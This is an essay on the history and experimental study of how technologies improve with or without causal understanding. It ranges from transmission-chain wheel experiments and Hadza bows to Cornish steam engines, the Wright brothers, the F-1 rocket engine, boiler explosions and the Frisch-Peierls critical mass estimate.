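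On their last try, the students at the start of the 14 chains averaged 123.6 metres per hour, or about 29 seconds for the metre, and those at the end averaged 145.7, or about 25 seconds. The fastest possible wheel would have managed about 154 metres per hour, so the chains closed roughly 70 percent of the gap. Meanwhile, the average test score went from 4.60 out of ten to 4.47. *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, in Scientific American, quotes Derex as saying, "They had no clue about why it works." That is a little stronger than the scores warrant, since pure guessing would have given 3.3.

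With only 14 students at each position in the chain, a small rise in understanding could have gone unnoticed. The 95 percent interval for the change in score per generation runs from a loss of 0.34 to a gain of 0.25. The data are therefore just compatible with a gain of one question in ten over the whole chain, but not with a large gain.

Derex and colleagues ran a second set of 14 chains, in which each student wrote a short theory for the next student, beginning with the words "The wheel covers the distance faster when". The wheels' speed improved at much the same rate as before, and the test scores again hardly changed.

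Most of the theories were poor. Of the 56 students who inherited one, 15 received a correct statement about inertia alone, 17 about the centre of mass alone, and only 6 about both. The other 18 inherited irrelevant theories.

Inheriting a partial theory changed which wheels students built. Students who had read that the weights should be near the hub mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They never saw what happens when the centre of mass moves, and they scored worse on questions about it than students who had inherited no theory. Students who had read about the centre of mass built lopsided wheels and did worse on questions about inertia. The same pattern appeared among students without a theory who happened to build only one kind of wheel. This suggests that the theories lowered scores by narrowing the range of wheels students tried, and not just by directing their attention elsewhere.

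In the wheel experiment this did no overall harm, because participants had only two principles to learn and a gain on one made up for a loss on the other. A bow involves many more principles, so a maker who learned one and stopped looking for others could end up much worse off.

However, advice does not always narrow a search. In *Socially guided individual learning mitigates the double-edged sword of pedagogy*, Perez and Derex (2026) gave some of their 400 participants a finished solution to a problem and others only a rule of thumb. Those with the rule of thumb explored more often and more widely, and both groups beat the person they had learned from. The students in Lille, by contrast, received a theory along with two finished settings. A rule of thumb may leave people freer to explore when they have no finished answer to copy.

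### Two more wheels and a quarrel about tests

When Osiurak read the title of the Lille paper, he and his colleague Emanuelle Reynaud were writing a long article in favour of technical reasoning, so the result was unwelcome. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, Osiurak explains that they soon became suspicious of the test, in which "no difference" was never the right answer. A student who assumed that each of the three answers would be correct about equally often might choose it a third of the time, and would lose about three marks out of ten for a reason that had little to do with understanding wheels.

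The Lyon team therefore built its own wheel and wrote two new tests, each with 24 questions and four possible answers, none of which was "no difference". They also tested a control group who had never used the wheel. This time, in results published in 2021, understanding rose along the chains together with speed. A follow-up, *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, gave participants only partial or degraded information about what their predecessors had done. The wheels still improved and understanding rose again. Plain copying is less able to explain this result, because participants had less to copy.

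A third team, in Gothenburg, tried to find out why the first two disagreed. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, recruited 90 people and put them in 18 chains of five. Six chains followed the Lille procedure with written theories. In another six, the experimenter stopped twice to ask participants about their reasoning. In the last six, participants passed on their two best settings instead of their two most recent. These variations made little difference. The wheels got faster in all the groups and were close to the maximum by the fourth person.

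The Gothenburg team measured understanding in two ways. They used the ten pairs of wheels from Lille, without the "no difference" option, and they graded each written theory from 0 to 4, with up to two points for inertia and two for the centre of mass. The two measures gave different answers:

| Experiment | Measure of understanding | Did it rise with speed? |
|---|---|---|
| Lille, 2019 | Ten pairs of wheels, with "no difference" as an option | No |
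| Lyon, 2021 | Two tests of 24 questions, without that option | Yes |
| Gothenburg, 2024 | The ten Lille pairs, without that option | Slight rise over generations, but no link with speed |
| Gothenburg, 2024 | Written theories, graded from 0 to 4 | Yes |

The misleading option that Osiurak criticised can't be the whole explanation. When the Gothenburg researchers removed it and kept the pairs, scores on the pairs were still unrelated to how fast a person's wheel was or how good that person's theory was. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed. Participants had practised building wheels, but the test required comparing pictures of wheels, which is a different skill.

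This is partly right, but a written theory is also an imperfect measure of understanding. Participants in Gothenburg could see the previous person's theory and the matching settings, so someone who inherited a fast wheel could write a respectable theory by describing it, without being able to say what would happen if one of the weights moved. If understanding means having a causal model, predicting which of two unfamiliar wheels will win is the right kind of test, even if using ten pictures was a crude version of it. The theories also got worse in the fifth generation, whose members knew that nobody would read them, so the grades reflect effort as well as knowledge.

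Even if the Lyon result is right, improving the wheels may have led to better understanding, rather than the reverse. Högberg and colleagues report that people in the Lyon experiment who worked on the wheel without any inherited information also came to understand it better, while people who had never used it understood it less well. So a chain could improve its wheel mainly by keeping fast settings, and its members could learn some physics along the way.

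### Bows and bitter manioc

Using a computer to adjust an unfamiliar wheel for twenty minutes is not much like making tools for a living. Participants in Gothenburg often failed to notice the real wheel in front of them and were surprised to find that their sliders controlled it. People who have made and used the same tool since childhood might understand it far better than these participants understood the wheel.

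Jacob Harris, Boyd and Brian Wood looked for such people among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania who get most of their meat with bows. According to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021), more than 95 percent of Hadza men own a bow, and boys as young as three start trying to make one in imitation of their elders. Harris and Wood lived with Hadza hunters for several months and interviewed 64 skilled bow-makers, aged 15 to 77, in five camps.

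Researchers asked bow-makers to predict how small changes to a bow would affect arrow speed or noise. One question concerned draw weight, the force needed to pull the string back, and another concerned brace height, the distance between the string and the inside of the bow at rest. A higher draw weight generally makes the arrow faster but the bow harder to pull. A greater brace height generally makes the arrow slower, because the string pushes it over a shorter distance. A maker has to balance many such effects at once.

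The researchers compared the answers with engineering research on bows and found that the Hadza understood some of the trade-offs but not others. Some design choices seemed to follow custom rather than an attempt to get the best performance. Older men did no better than younger ones, and nobody stood out as especially knowledgeable, although earlier researchers had reported that the Hadza recognise experts in crafts such as arrow making.

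This is stronger evidence than another student experiment would be, because people depend on the bow for food. It shows that people can make a very good bow, and pass on how to make it, without fully understanding how it works. It is weaker evidence about how the bow was improved, because nobody can interview the people who improved it, and some of them may have known more than their descendants do. The Gothenburg objection also applies to some extent, since a man may choose the right wood by feel and still give a wrong answer about what would happen if he changed it.

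A little reasoning can do harm when people prepare manioc, or cassava, a root crop whose bitter varieties contain compounds that release cyanide. Thorough leaching and toasting make it safe to eat. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, which takes the example from Henrich, points out that cyanide causes serious long-term harm in amounts too small to taste.

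Suppose a cook leaves out one step in processing cassava to save work. The food tastes the same and nobody falls ill that evening, so by every measure she has, the shorter recipe is an improvement. The harm may appear only years later. Badly processed cassava can cause acute cyanide poisoning and konzo, a paralytic disease, among people in rural sub-Saharan Africa who depend heavily on it, according to *β-Glucosidase Activity of Lactiplantibacillus plantarum*.

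The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* explains that Henrich uses the term causal opacity for practices like this, whose reasons are hidden from the people who follow them. A cook who copies every step is safer than one who keeps only the steps whose purpose she can see. It is harder to say how anyone arrived at the full procedure. If no single cook could see the benefit, presumably families or villages that processed their manioc more thoroughly stayed healthier, and others gradually copied them. That would be a slow search with a very noisy measure of success, and it left no records.

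### When the materials change

Copying a method works while circumstances stay the same. When materials or surroundings change, the method may need to change too, and a person who doesn't know why it worked may change the wrong thing. O'Madagain and Tomasello (2022) raise this objection to both the manioc example and the wheel experiment in *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*.

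In one thought experiment, an apprentice has watched adults wrap sinew around an arrow just below its stone tip. The wrapping is mainly there to stop the shaft from splitting on impact, though it looks as if it holds the tip on. The apprentice later moves somewhere without sinew. If she thinks the wrapping holds the tip on, she may use a copper ring instead, and the shaft will split the first time the arrow hits something. If the adults had told her the real reason, she would have looked for something that reinforces the shaft, such as a strip of cloth.

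An apprentice who doesn't know the reason can still watch the arrow split and try something else, and after a few broken arrows she may find a wrapping that works. But she can't skip the failures, so knowing the reason matters more when failures do more harm. A broken arrow is easy to replace, whereas failures with manioc would paralyze people. O'Madagain and Tomasello also discuss a knot for tying up a canoe, where the only convincing test is a storm that carries off the canoes with bad knots. A villager who can judge the explanation for a knot doesn't need to wait for the storm.

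People sometimes adapt inherited procedures to new needs. *Adaptations in the transformation of cassava* (2023) concerns Parikwene people in French Guiana who have changed how they prepare cassava in order to manage diabetes. People can revise one part of a recipe without knowing the reason for every other part.

A related limit affects designs that have already been improved a great deal. Three years after the wheel experiment, Derex distinguished between improving a tool that relies on a fixed set of physical effects and introducing a new one. Chimpanzees make crude spears by biting the ends of branches. They could presumably get better at biting, but biting crushes and wets the fibres, which limits how sharp the point can get. To make a sharper point, they would need to cut the wood with a sharp stone. Early bicycles had pedals fixed to the front wheel, and makers built larger and larger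 front wheels to gain speed until the machines became dangerously unstable. Makers escaped this local optimum by adding a chain drive, which allowed a bicycle with small wheels to go fast.

Derex thinks that the first kind of improvement needs little causal knowledge and that the second probably needs more. Sometimes a new effect is useful at once and people can find it by accident, as when stones used for cracking nuts break and leave sharp flakes. But a bent stick that springs back is no use to a hunter until someone combines it with a string and an arrow. Someone has to see that the effect might be useful, and then spend time on it before getting any reward.

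The wheel experiments could not test this because their participants could only tune the wheel by moving four weights. They could not oil the axle or take off a spoke.

### How much the students already knew

The Lille students also chose their settings far less blindly than a bacterium mutates. Each chain had 25 tries among 20,736 settings, or about one setting in 800. Yet their wheels clustered in a promising region, with the centre of mass either at the hub or above it and to the right. If students had placed the weights at random, only about 22 percent of wheels would have fallen in that region. The students seem to have begun with a rough sense that extra weight at the top right would help the wheel get going. Derex and his co-authors acknowledged that this sense certainly sped up the improvement, but they could not tell whether it came from school, from handling similar objects or from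 some inborn feel for how things move.

Participants in Gothenburg also began with their own ideas, and sometimes kept them when an inherited theory conflicted with them. Högberg and colleagues think the weights' starting positions may also have given participants a hint. Olivier Morin, a researcher who was not involved in the experiments, told Scientific American that an imperfect understanding of a technology is still some understanding, and that learners "do not tinker at random". Derex and his colleagues do not deny this, although Boyd still thinks the evidence on the whole favours culture over individual ingenuity.

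The people in the wheel experiments and the Hadza interviews understood part of what they were improving. With a few correct hunches about where to look and a record of what the last person tried, the chains of participants in Lille got most of the way to the best possible wheel without a measurable gain in understanding. To find out how much the hunches contributed, someone would have to make random changes to the same wheel, keep the faster setting each time, and measure its speed after 25 tries.

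## Engines and aircraft improved before their theory was known

The students in Lille sped up a wheel by sliding four weights. Engineers have improved machines in a similar way for decades at a time, with better measurements and much more money at stake. The steam engine is one of LeCun's examples of a technology that came before its theory. It has some of the best records of this kind of improvement, because mine owners wanted to know how much coal they were burning.

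### Twenty times as much water for the same coal

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Devon, built an engine to pump water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder below a piston, and a jet of cold water condensed it, leaving a partial vacuum. The air above pushed the piston down, which tilted a beam and lifted the pump rod at its other end. The jet also cooled the cylinder, so the next charge of steam had to reheat it, which wasted a lot of coal. Coal mines could afford the waste, but the copper and tin mines of Cornwall couldn't, because they had to buy coal shipped from Wales.

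Engineers compared engines by their *duty*, the number of pounds of water an engine raised by one foot for each bushel (84 pounds) of coal. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) describes how the engineer John Smeaton increased it. Smeaton built a small model of Newcomen's engine, changed one component at a time and measured the result, until he had found the best size and setting for each. He had used this method, called *parameter variation*, on model waterwheels in the 1750s, and found that wheels fed from above were about twice as efficient as wheels pushed from below. The full-size engine he built in 1772 had a duty of 9.45 million, nearly double that of earlier engines, although it used no new principle.

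James Watt's engine, patented in 1769, introduced a separate vessel for condensing the steam. The vessel stayed cold, so the cylinder could stay hot, which roughly doubled the duty again. Cornish engineers later combined Watt's condenser with higher-pressure steam and shut off the supply early in each stroke, so that the steam already in the cylinder did the rest of the work by expanding.

A bushel of good coal gives off heat equivalent to roughly 900 million foot-pounds of work, which allows a rough estimate of each engine's efficiency:

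| Date | Engine or theory | Duty (millions) | Share of heat turned into work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1772 | Newcomen engines | about 5 | 0.5% |
| 1772 | Smeaton's Newcomen engine | 9.45 | 1% |
| 1770s | Watt's first engines | 18 | 2% |
| By 1800 | Watt's established design | 26 | 3% |
| 1821 | Best Cornish engines | 47 | 5% |
| 1824 | *Carnot's theory of heat engines* | | |
| By 1844 | Best Cornish engines | over 100 | 11% |
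| About 1850 | *Thermodynamics* | | |

Sadi Carnot, a French army engineer, argued in 1824 that the most work an engine can get from heat depends only on the temperatures between which it operates. Few engineers read him. Around 1850 Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) combined his idea with the discovery that heat and work can turn into each other, and the result was thermodynamics. It sets an upper limit on the share of heat that an engine can turn into work:

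1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For an engine that takes in steam at 100 °C and condenses it at 40 °C, the limit is 1 − 313/373, or 16 percent. Steam at about three and a half times atmospheric pressure has a temperature of 140 °C, which raises the limit to 24 percent. High pressure helps because it makes the steam hotter. The Cornish engineers more than doubled the duty of their best engines without knowing this.

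Following the accepted theory of heat would have led engineers to stop improving the steam engine. In 1838 G. H. Palmer used that theory, which treated heat as an indestructible fluid, to calculate that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million. According to Nuvolari, in *Data for engineering design*, Palmer told the Institution of Civil Engineers that the Cornish figures exceeded natural limits. By then the best Cornish engines had exceeded his limit for at least seventeen years.

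### Lean's Engine Reporter

For a decade after Watt's patent expired in 1800, Cornish mine owners were content to stop paying him royalties and neglected their engines. In 1811 a group of mine managers began publishing a monthly journal, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, which gave each pumping engine's duty, main dimensions and operating methods. A counter in a locked box recorded the strokes, which made the duty hard to exaggerate. An engineer designing a new engine could see which existing ones did best, copy them and change a detail, and his result would appear in a later issue.

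Nuvolari calls this *collective invention*, the economist Robert Allen's term for rivals freely telling one another how their designs perform. It combined many separate searches for a better engine into one. The method suited steam engines because many things affected the duty, including the boiler, the pressure and the pump rods, and nobody could calculate their combined effect. The engineer William Pole wrote in 1844 that the changes had been too small and gradual for anyone to say who had made which. Yet the average duty had risen from 28 million in 1821 to over 50 million. Some engineers also persisted with unusual designs, such as two-cylinder engines, which made it less likely that everyone would settle on the same local optimum.

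Rivals in Cornwall had reasons to share what they knew. Investors usually held shares in several mines, so they gained when engines improved anywhere in the county. Engineers worked from one commission to the next, and a high figure in the *Reporter* was good advertising. Both groups also remembered Watt, who had charged a third of the value of the coal his engines saved and used his patent to block local inventors. Cornwall's share of British steam engine patents fell from 9.4 percent before 1813 to 0.9 percent in the following forty years, even though Nuvolari thinks the county led the world in steam engine practice during that period.

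It is less certain how much of the gain came from sharing. Richard Trevithick built the first high-pressure engine of the Cornish type at about the time the *Reporter* began, and did not patent it. Copper mining was also expanding, so engineers had many new engines to experiment on. The textile towns of Lancashire had no such journal and mostly kept to low pressure until the late 1840s, but coal was cheaper there, so mill owners also had less reason to save it.

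The rapid gains ended in about 1846. Cornish mining later declined, which makes it hard to tell how much of the slowdown happened because the design had reached its limits and how much because owners had stopped paying for better engines.

### What Newcomen and Watt already knew

None of these engineers had a correct theory of heat, but they did know some relevant physics. Newcomen's engine works by air pressure, which Europeans had understood only since the 1640s, when Evangelista Torricelli explained why mercury stands in a barometer. The piston of the 1712 engine was 21 inches across, so with a perfect vacuum beneath it, the air would have pressed on it with a force of more than two tons. Someone who thought air weighed nothing would have had little reason to build such a machine.

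In 1690 the French physicist Denis Papin described a small cylinder in which condensing steam let atmospheric pressure push a piston down. Thomas Savery, who patented a steam pump in 1698, was a keen student of Papin's lectures, according to Wonders of World Engineering's *steam engine*. Nobody knows how much of this work reached Newcomen.

Historians still disagree about whether Watt's condenser came from Joseph Black's theory of latent heat. Black, a chemist, had discovered latent heat at the University of Glasgow, for which Watt was repairing a model Newcomen engine in the winter of 1763–64. Latent heat is the large amount of heat that water absorbs when it turns to steam, without getting hotter, and gives back when the steam condenses. Watt's friend John Robison said Black's theory had led to the condenser. Watt denied it, though he said he had learned from Black how to reason and experiment.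 Some historians reply that Watt and his contemporaries regarded the condenser as a chemical invention, which would bring it closer to Black's work than Watt's denial suggests.

Whatever he owed to Black, Watt arrived at the separate condenser through measurement and reasoning, not by trying parts at random. He measured how much steam the model engine used, found that it was several times the cylinder's capacity, and worked out that most of it went into reheating the cold metal. He could therefore predict that condensing the steam outside the cylinder would save coal. He understood what caused the waste, although he had no general theory of heat. Smeaton had used tests to make the same kind of engine about as good as it could be without a separate condenser, but adjusting its existing parts would not have produced one.

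### Six feet of wind

The Wright brothers' aeroplane also depended on measurements that made up for a missing theory. In the summer of 1901 Wilbur and Orville Wright flew a glider that lifted only about a third as much as they had calculated. Their formula was

L = k S V² C

where L is the lift in pounds, S the wing area in square feet and V the air speed in miles per hour. The number k gives the pressure of moving air on a flat plate. The usual value, 0.005, went back to a paper on mills that Smeaton had published in 1759. C compares a curved wing with a flat plate, and the Wrights took it from a table by the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal.

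That autumn they built a wind tunnel, a wooden box six feet long with a fan at one end. They put a balance inside, made from hacksaw blades and bicycle spokes, which compared the lift of a small metal wing with the push of the same wind on flat plates. The angle at which the balance came to rest gave C directly. They did not have to know k or even the exact wind speed, because both affected the wing and the plates equally.

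Lilienthal's table proved fairly accurate for the wing shape he had used, but the Wrights had applied it to wings with a different outline and a shallower curve. They also worked out from their glider flights that k, the air-pressure coefficient in the lift equation, was about 0.0033. Correcting k alone would have lowered the predicted lift by a third, so the remaining shortfall, a factor of about two, must have come mainly from the wings and how the Wrights had used the table.

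The Wright brothers tested scores of wing shapes and found that a long narrow wing does better than a short broad one of the same area. The wings of their 1901 glider were about three times as long as they were wide, and those of the 1902 glider, which flew well, more than six times. Mathematicians produced the first useful theory of lift between 1902 and 1906, and Ludwig Prandtl in Germany explained the advantage of long wings in 1918.

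The Wrights did need to know the form of the lift equation, an earlier empirical law that lift grows in proportion to wing area and to the square of speed. Without it, they could have learned nothing about a glider from measurements on a wing a few inches long.

### Forty-eight propellers

Propeller designers have the same difficulty with scale, and more variables to adjust. In 1916 William Durand and Everett Lesley of Stanford University began a series of propeller tests that lasted ten years. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer turned historian, made the tests a central example in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). The theories of the time could roughly explain why a propeller pulls, but were too inaccurate to predict which of two similar propellers would pull harder. Vincenti argued that engineers often make up for inadequate theory by collecting data systematically,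 and Nuvolari applies the same idea to the Cornish engines.

Durand varied five features of a propeller. He tested three values of the pitch, which is how far the blades would advance in one turn if they were cutting through something solid. He tested two values of each of the other four, such as the width of the blades and the shape of their cross-section. Covering every combination required 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 wooden models, each three feet across. This takes more models than changing one feature at a time, but it can reveal, for example, that a wide blade improves performance at one pitch and reduces it at another.

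To apply the results to full-size propellers, Durand used dimensionless numbers, which are ratios whose units cancel. Suppose that for a given shape of propeller the thrust T depends only on the density of the air ρ, the diameter D, the number of turns per second n, and the speed of flight V. The quantity ρn²D⁴ has the units of a force, so dividing the thrust by it leaves a pure number. V/nD, the distance flown per turn measured in diameters, is another. A physical law can't depend on whether someone measures in feet or metres, so it must be possible to write it as a relation between pure numbers:

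T / ρn²D⁴ = some function of V/nD

Engineers don't know the function, so they measure it in a wind tunnel. Because four variables have been reduced to one, a single curve covers propellers of a given shape at every size.

For example, suppose a three-foot model propeller turns 1,800 times a minute in a 50 mph wind and produces 10 pounds of thrust. A nine-foot propeller on an aeroplane flying at 100 mph has the same V/nD if it turns 1,200 times a minute. Its thrust is then (2/3)² × 3⁴ = 36 times as large, or 360 pounds, and it needs (2/3)³ × 3⁵ = 72 times as much power. Since it delivers 36 times the thrust at twice the speed, its efficiency is the same as the model's.

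Engineers have to decide which quantities belong on the list, and Durand left out the viscosity, or stickiness, of air. Its effect depends on the Reynolds number, which is proportional to speed times size and is six times as high for the nine-foot propeller as for the model. To match it, the model would need a 300 mph wind and 10,800 turns a minute. Its blade tips would then move faster than sound, which would change the airflow in another way. Engineers usually can't match every number at once, so they match those they think matter most and check the result at full size.

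In 1924 Lesley tested five full-size propellers in flight. He and Durand reported that the propellers' efficiencies were close to those of the models, but that thrust and power were 6 to 10 percent higher than predicted from the models. Designers could allow for this difference and use the tables to choose a propeller for a given engine and aeroplane without being able to calculate the airflow around it.

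### Two thousand rocket tests

Models helped much less with the F-1, the engine that powered the first stage of the Saturn V moon rocket. An injector, a metal plate about a metre across, sprayed kerosene and liquid oxygen through small holes into the combustion chamber. If a ripple of pressure made the fuel burn faster in one place, the extra burning could strengthen the ripple. In the F-1 this produced a wave that spun around the chamber about 500 times a second. Sonny Morea, who managed the engine's development, told NASA that the wave would burn through the chamber in milliseconds.

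*Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (Oefelein and Yang, 1993) describes how engineers cured the F-1's combustion instability. Of 44 full-scale tests in 1959 and 1960, 20 became unstable spontaneously. In October 1962, NASA and the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, started Project First, which ran about 2,000 of the roughly 3,200 full-scale tests in the engine's development. The engineers tried 14 basic patterns of holes in the injector plate and 15 arrangements of baffles, metal dividers that stand up from the plate. The Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution* counts 210 different injectors.

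A test without a failure gives little information about a rare fault, so the engineers set off a powder charge of less than a gram inside the running engine. The blast caused a pressure disturbance about as large as the average chamber pressure, and they timed how long the engine took to settle. This time was a much better measure than whether an engine exploded.

One early injector with baffles never settled. When the engineers widened its fuel holes from 4 to 7 millimetres, it recovered in 0.42 seconds on average, and with holes of nearly 9 millimetres it took 0.20 seconds, though the times varied widely. Fitting a sloping ring around the edge of another injector cut the recovery time to less than 0.02 seconds, but the engine got less thrust from its fuel. At first, engines with baffles became unstable more often than those with flat plates, but the waves were weaker and less likely to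 wreck the engine.

Theory narrowed the search but was not enough to design an injector. Researchers at Princeton had concluded that a spinning wave could sustain itself if most of the fuel burned close to the injector, and experiments with a small rocket suggested that wider fuel holes would move the burning further away. This partial causal model correctly predicted the direction of the change. However, widening the holes in the same way failed to stabilise an engine without baffles, and small research chambers could not reproduce everything that happened to the droplets, flames and sound waves in the full-size engine.

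The engineers did not initially know whether wider holes helped because the streams of fuel were thicker or because they were slower. Separate tests later showed that the width itself mattered. A quarter of a century after the engine first flew, Oefelein and Yang still could not say whether the baffles mainly shielded the spray from the waves or weakened the waves further down the chamber. It was also unclear how fast-moving gas broke up the droplets. The two still considered full-scale test records the most reliable guide for designers.

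Between 1967 and 1973, 65 of these engines flew without any instability. Those flights alone would be weak evidence of safety, because 65 successes in a row are compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a fault in up to 4.5 percent of engines. With five engines per rocket, a fault that common would affect about one launch in five. The case for the engine's safety rested much more on the ground tests, in which it had repeatedly recovered from the bombs.

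### Exploding boilers

Early steamboat engineers had no such programme and learned about boilers largely from accidents. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in the safety of complex systems, describes this history in an article reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). Watt used steam at only 5 to 15 pounds per square inch and campaigned against higher pressures, which he expected to kill people. After his patent expired, others built high-pressure engines. The Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848.

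Leveson's explanation is that engineers knew a fair amount about how steam behaved in an engine's cylinder but little about how pressure built up in a boiler or how corrosion weakened it. They added safety valves, and lead plugs meant to melt if the boiler overheated, but the number of explosions kept rising. Operators also contributed, since many had little training and some disabled the valves to get more work out of the engine.

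In 1830 the Franklin Institute, a society for the mechanical arts in Philadelphia, began investigating boiler explosions, and the federal government paid for the apparatus. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes the experiments. When the investigators pumped cold water into an overheated boiler, the pressure fell, although many engineers had believed the water would flash into steam and burst the boiler. The team also blew up test boilers in an abandoned quarry by raising the pressure slowly, although steamboat men had believed that only a sudden rise could cause an explosion. The fusible plugs were unreliable because steam pressure could squeeze some of the metals out of their alloy. The physicist Alexander Dallas Bache suggested enclosing the alloy in a tube, where heat could reach it but pressure could not.

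Congress passed a law in 1838, after the steamboat *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati, but it gave inspectors no standards to apply. A second law, in 1852, required them to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure, and let them license engineers. The number of accidents on steamboats fell. Boilers on land had no such law, and in 1905 boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States, against 14 in Britain, which had enforced high standards by then. (These totals take no account of how many boilers each country had.)

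In Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, the boilers illustrate a general rule that when inventions get ahead of science, accidents increase until science catches up. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, give reason to doubt that the rule is so simple. They estimated how far people travelled by steamboat on the western rivers, where most of the explosions happened. From their yearly figures one can work out the following:

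| Years | Explosions | Distance travelled per explosion (person-miles) |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1829 | 17 | 26 million |
| 1847–1851 | 68 | 115 million |
| 1853–1860 | 47 | 440 million |

Explosions became more common because traffic grew enormously, but each mile of travel became safer. The 1838 law had no measurable effect on this trend, but the 1852 law did. In 1853 there were less than a quarter as many explosions per mile as expected from the earlier trend. Langlois and colleagues suggest that government research may have done more than regulation, though their statistics can't separate the two. The Franklin Institute's findings reached few boatmen until 1849, when the government printed 10,000 copies of a report summarising them.

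Some of the earlier progress therefore came from ordinary trial and error. Boatmen had noticed that boilers tended to explode when the water was low. This often happened at landings, because the feed pump stopped when the engine did. They were wrong about why low water was dangerous, but the observation was enough to lead to a good remedy, the "doctor", a separate pump that kept the boiler full while the boat stood still. Most boats had one by about 1850. That was after more than thirty years in which each new piece of evidence could be an explosion on a boat carrying passengers.

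## Technologies that needed a theory first

Newcomen's engine wasted nearly all the energy in its coal, but it pumped water, so later engineers had something to measure and improve. Some technologies have no crude early version. Half the uranium needed for a nuclear explosion produces no explosion, and without a neutron counter nobody would notice it doing anything. An inventor working by trial and error would have no partial successes to build on, just as the burglar at Simon's safe can't tell when one dial is set correctly if the dials don't click.

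A theory can get people past this point by showing that something untried should work and roughly where to look for it. It can also rule out a whole class of attempts before anyone tries them.

### Six hundred grams of uranium

When a neutron hits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus may split. This fission releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Physicists knew this by 1940, but there seemed to be good arguments against a bomb. More than 99 percent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which absorbs too many neutrons for a chain reaction to keep going. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had argued that the fission seen with slow neutrons came from a rarer form, uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium.

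In about February 1940, Otto Frisch asked Rudolf Peierls, a fellow refugee physicist at the University of Birmingham, what would happen in a large lump of pure uranium-235 (Reed, 2025, *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*). Nobody had such a lump, but Peierls had already published a formula for the *critical mass*, though he had not put any numbers into it. The critical mass is the amount in which fission produces new neutrons just as fast as they escape through the surface.

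In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, a report to the British government, Frisch and Peierls (1940) began by ruling out a bomb that relied on slow neutrons. Other physicists had tried mixing uranium with water, which slows neutrons down and makes them better at causing fission. But a slow neutron takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to hit a nucleus. In that time the hot uranium would expand and let the neutrons escape, so the bomb would be no stronger than an ordinary one. Fast neutrons in pure uranium-235, by contrast, would multiply by a factor of 2.7 every four billionths of a second. At that rate, it takes about 56 steps, or less than a quarter of a millionth of a second, for one neutron to become as many as there are atoms in a kilogram of uranium.

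To estimate the critical mass, they needed to know how far a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus. This average distance is

λ = 1 / nσ

where n is the number of nuclei in a cubic centimetre and σ is the cross-section, the target area that each nucleus presents. Physicists measure cross-sections in barns (10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). Frisch and Peierls assumed that σ was 10 barns and that the metal had a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre, which makes λ 2.6 cm. Peierls's theory put the critical radius at 0.8λ, or 2.1 cm. A sphere of that size weighs about 600 grams.

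The true figure is 46 kg, about 77 times as much, according to Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*. The main error was the cross-section, which is really about 1.2 barns. Because the critical radius is proportional to λ, the critical mass M depends on density ρ and cross-section like this:

M ∝ 1 / ρ²σ³

Making σ eight times too large therefore makes the mass about 500 times too small. Other errors partly cancelled this. With modern values for the density and cross-section, the rule of 0.8λ gives about 190 kg, four times too much. The rule leaves out the scattering of neutrons off nuclei without fission, which keeps the neutrons inside the sphere longer, and it assumes slightly too few neutrons per fission.

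Pearson (2024), in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, describes the cross-section of 10 barns as a conjecture. A measurement by Merle Tuve in Washington, already in print, implied about 0.4 barns, which was too low. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) criticises both the invented cross-section and the neglect of scattering as physically wrong, whereas *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) calls the analysis "fundamentally sound". These verdicts are compatible because Frisch and Peierls had identified the right material and the right kind of reaction, but put a bad number into a roughly correct formula. Other physicists could see which number to check. James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, realised that the cross-section was too high and soon had Frisch helping to measure it in Liverpool.

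| Date | Who made the estimate | Critical mass of uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | 0.6 kg |
| Summer 1941 | MAUD Committee (Britain) | 9 kg "most likely", 43 kg "pessimistic" |
| November 1941 | National Academy of Sciences (US) | 2–100 kg |
| February 1942 | Gregory Breit and Robert Oppenheimer | 5 kg |
| April 1943 | Oppenheimer, at Los Alamos | 60 kg |
| Today | | 46 kg |

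The British government set up the MAUD Committee in response to the memorandum, and the committee's report helped persuade the United States to build the bomb. The error may have made the idea easier to accept. Frisch and Peierls thought that 100,000 glass or metal tubes, kept hot on one side and cold on the other, could separate 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. Such a plant would take six days to make 600 grams, but fifteen months to make 46 kg. A large country at war could still manage that, so their main conclusion held after the correction, though it would not have held if a bomb had needed several tons.

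*Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) reports that the German physicist Werner Heisenberg's estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from ten kilograms to several tons, depending on the occasion. When he heard about the Hiroshima bomb in August 1945, he doubted that the Americans could have obtained two tons of it. Much of the basic physics had been public since 1939, but working out the amount still required a careful calculation.

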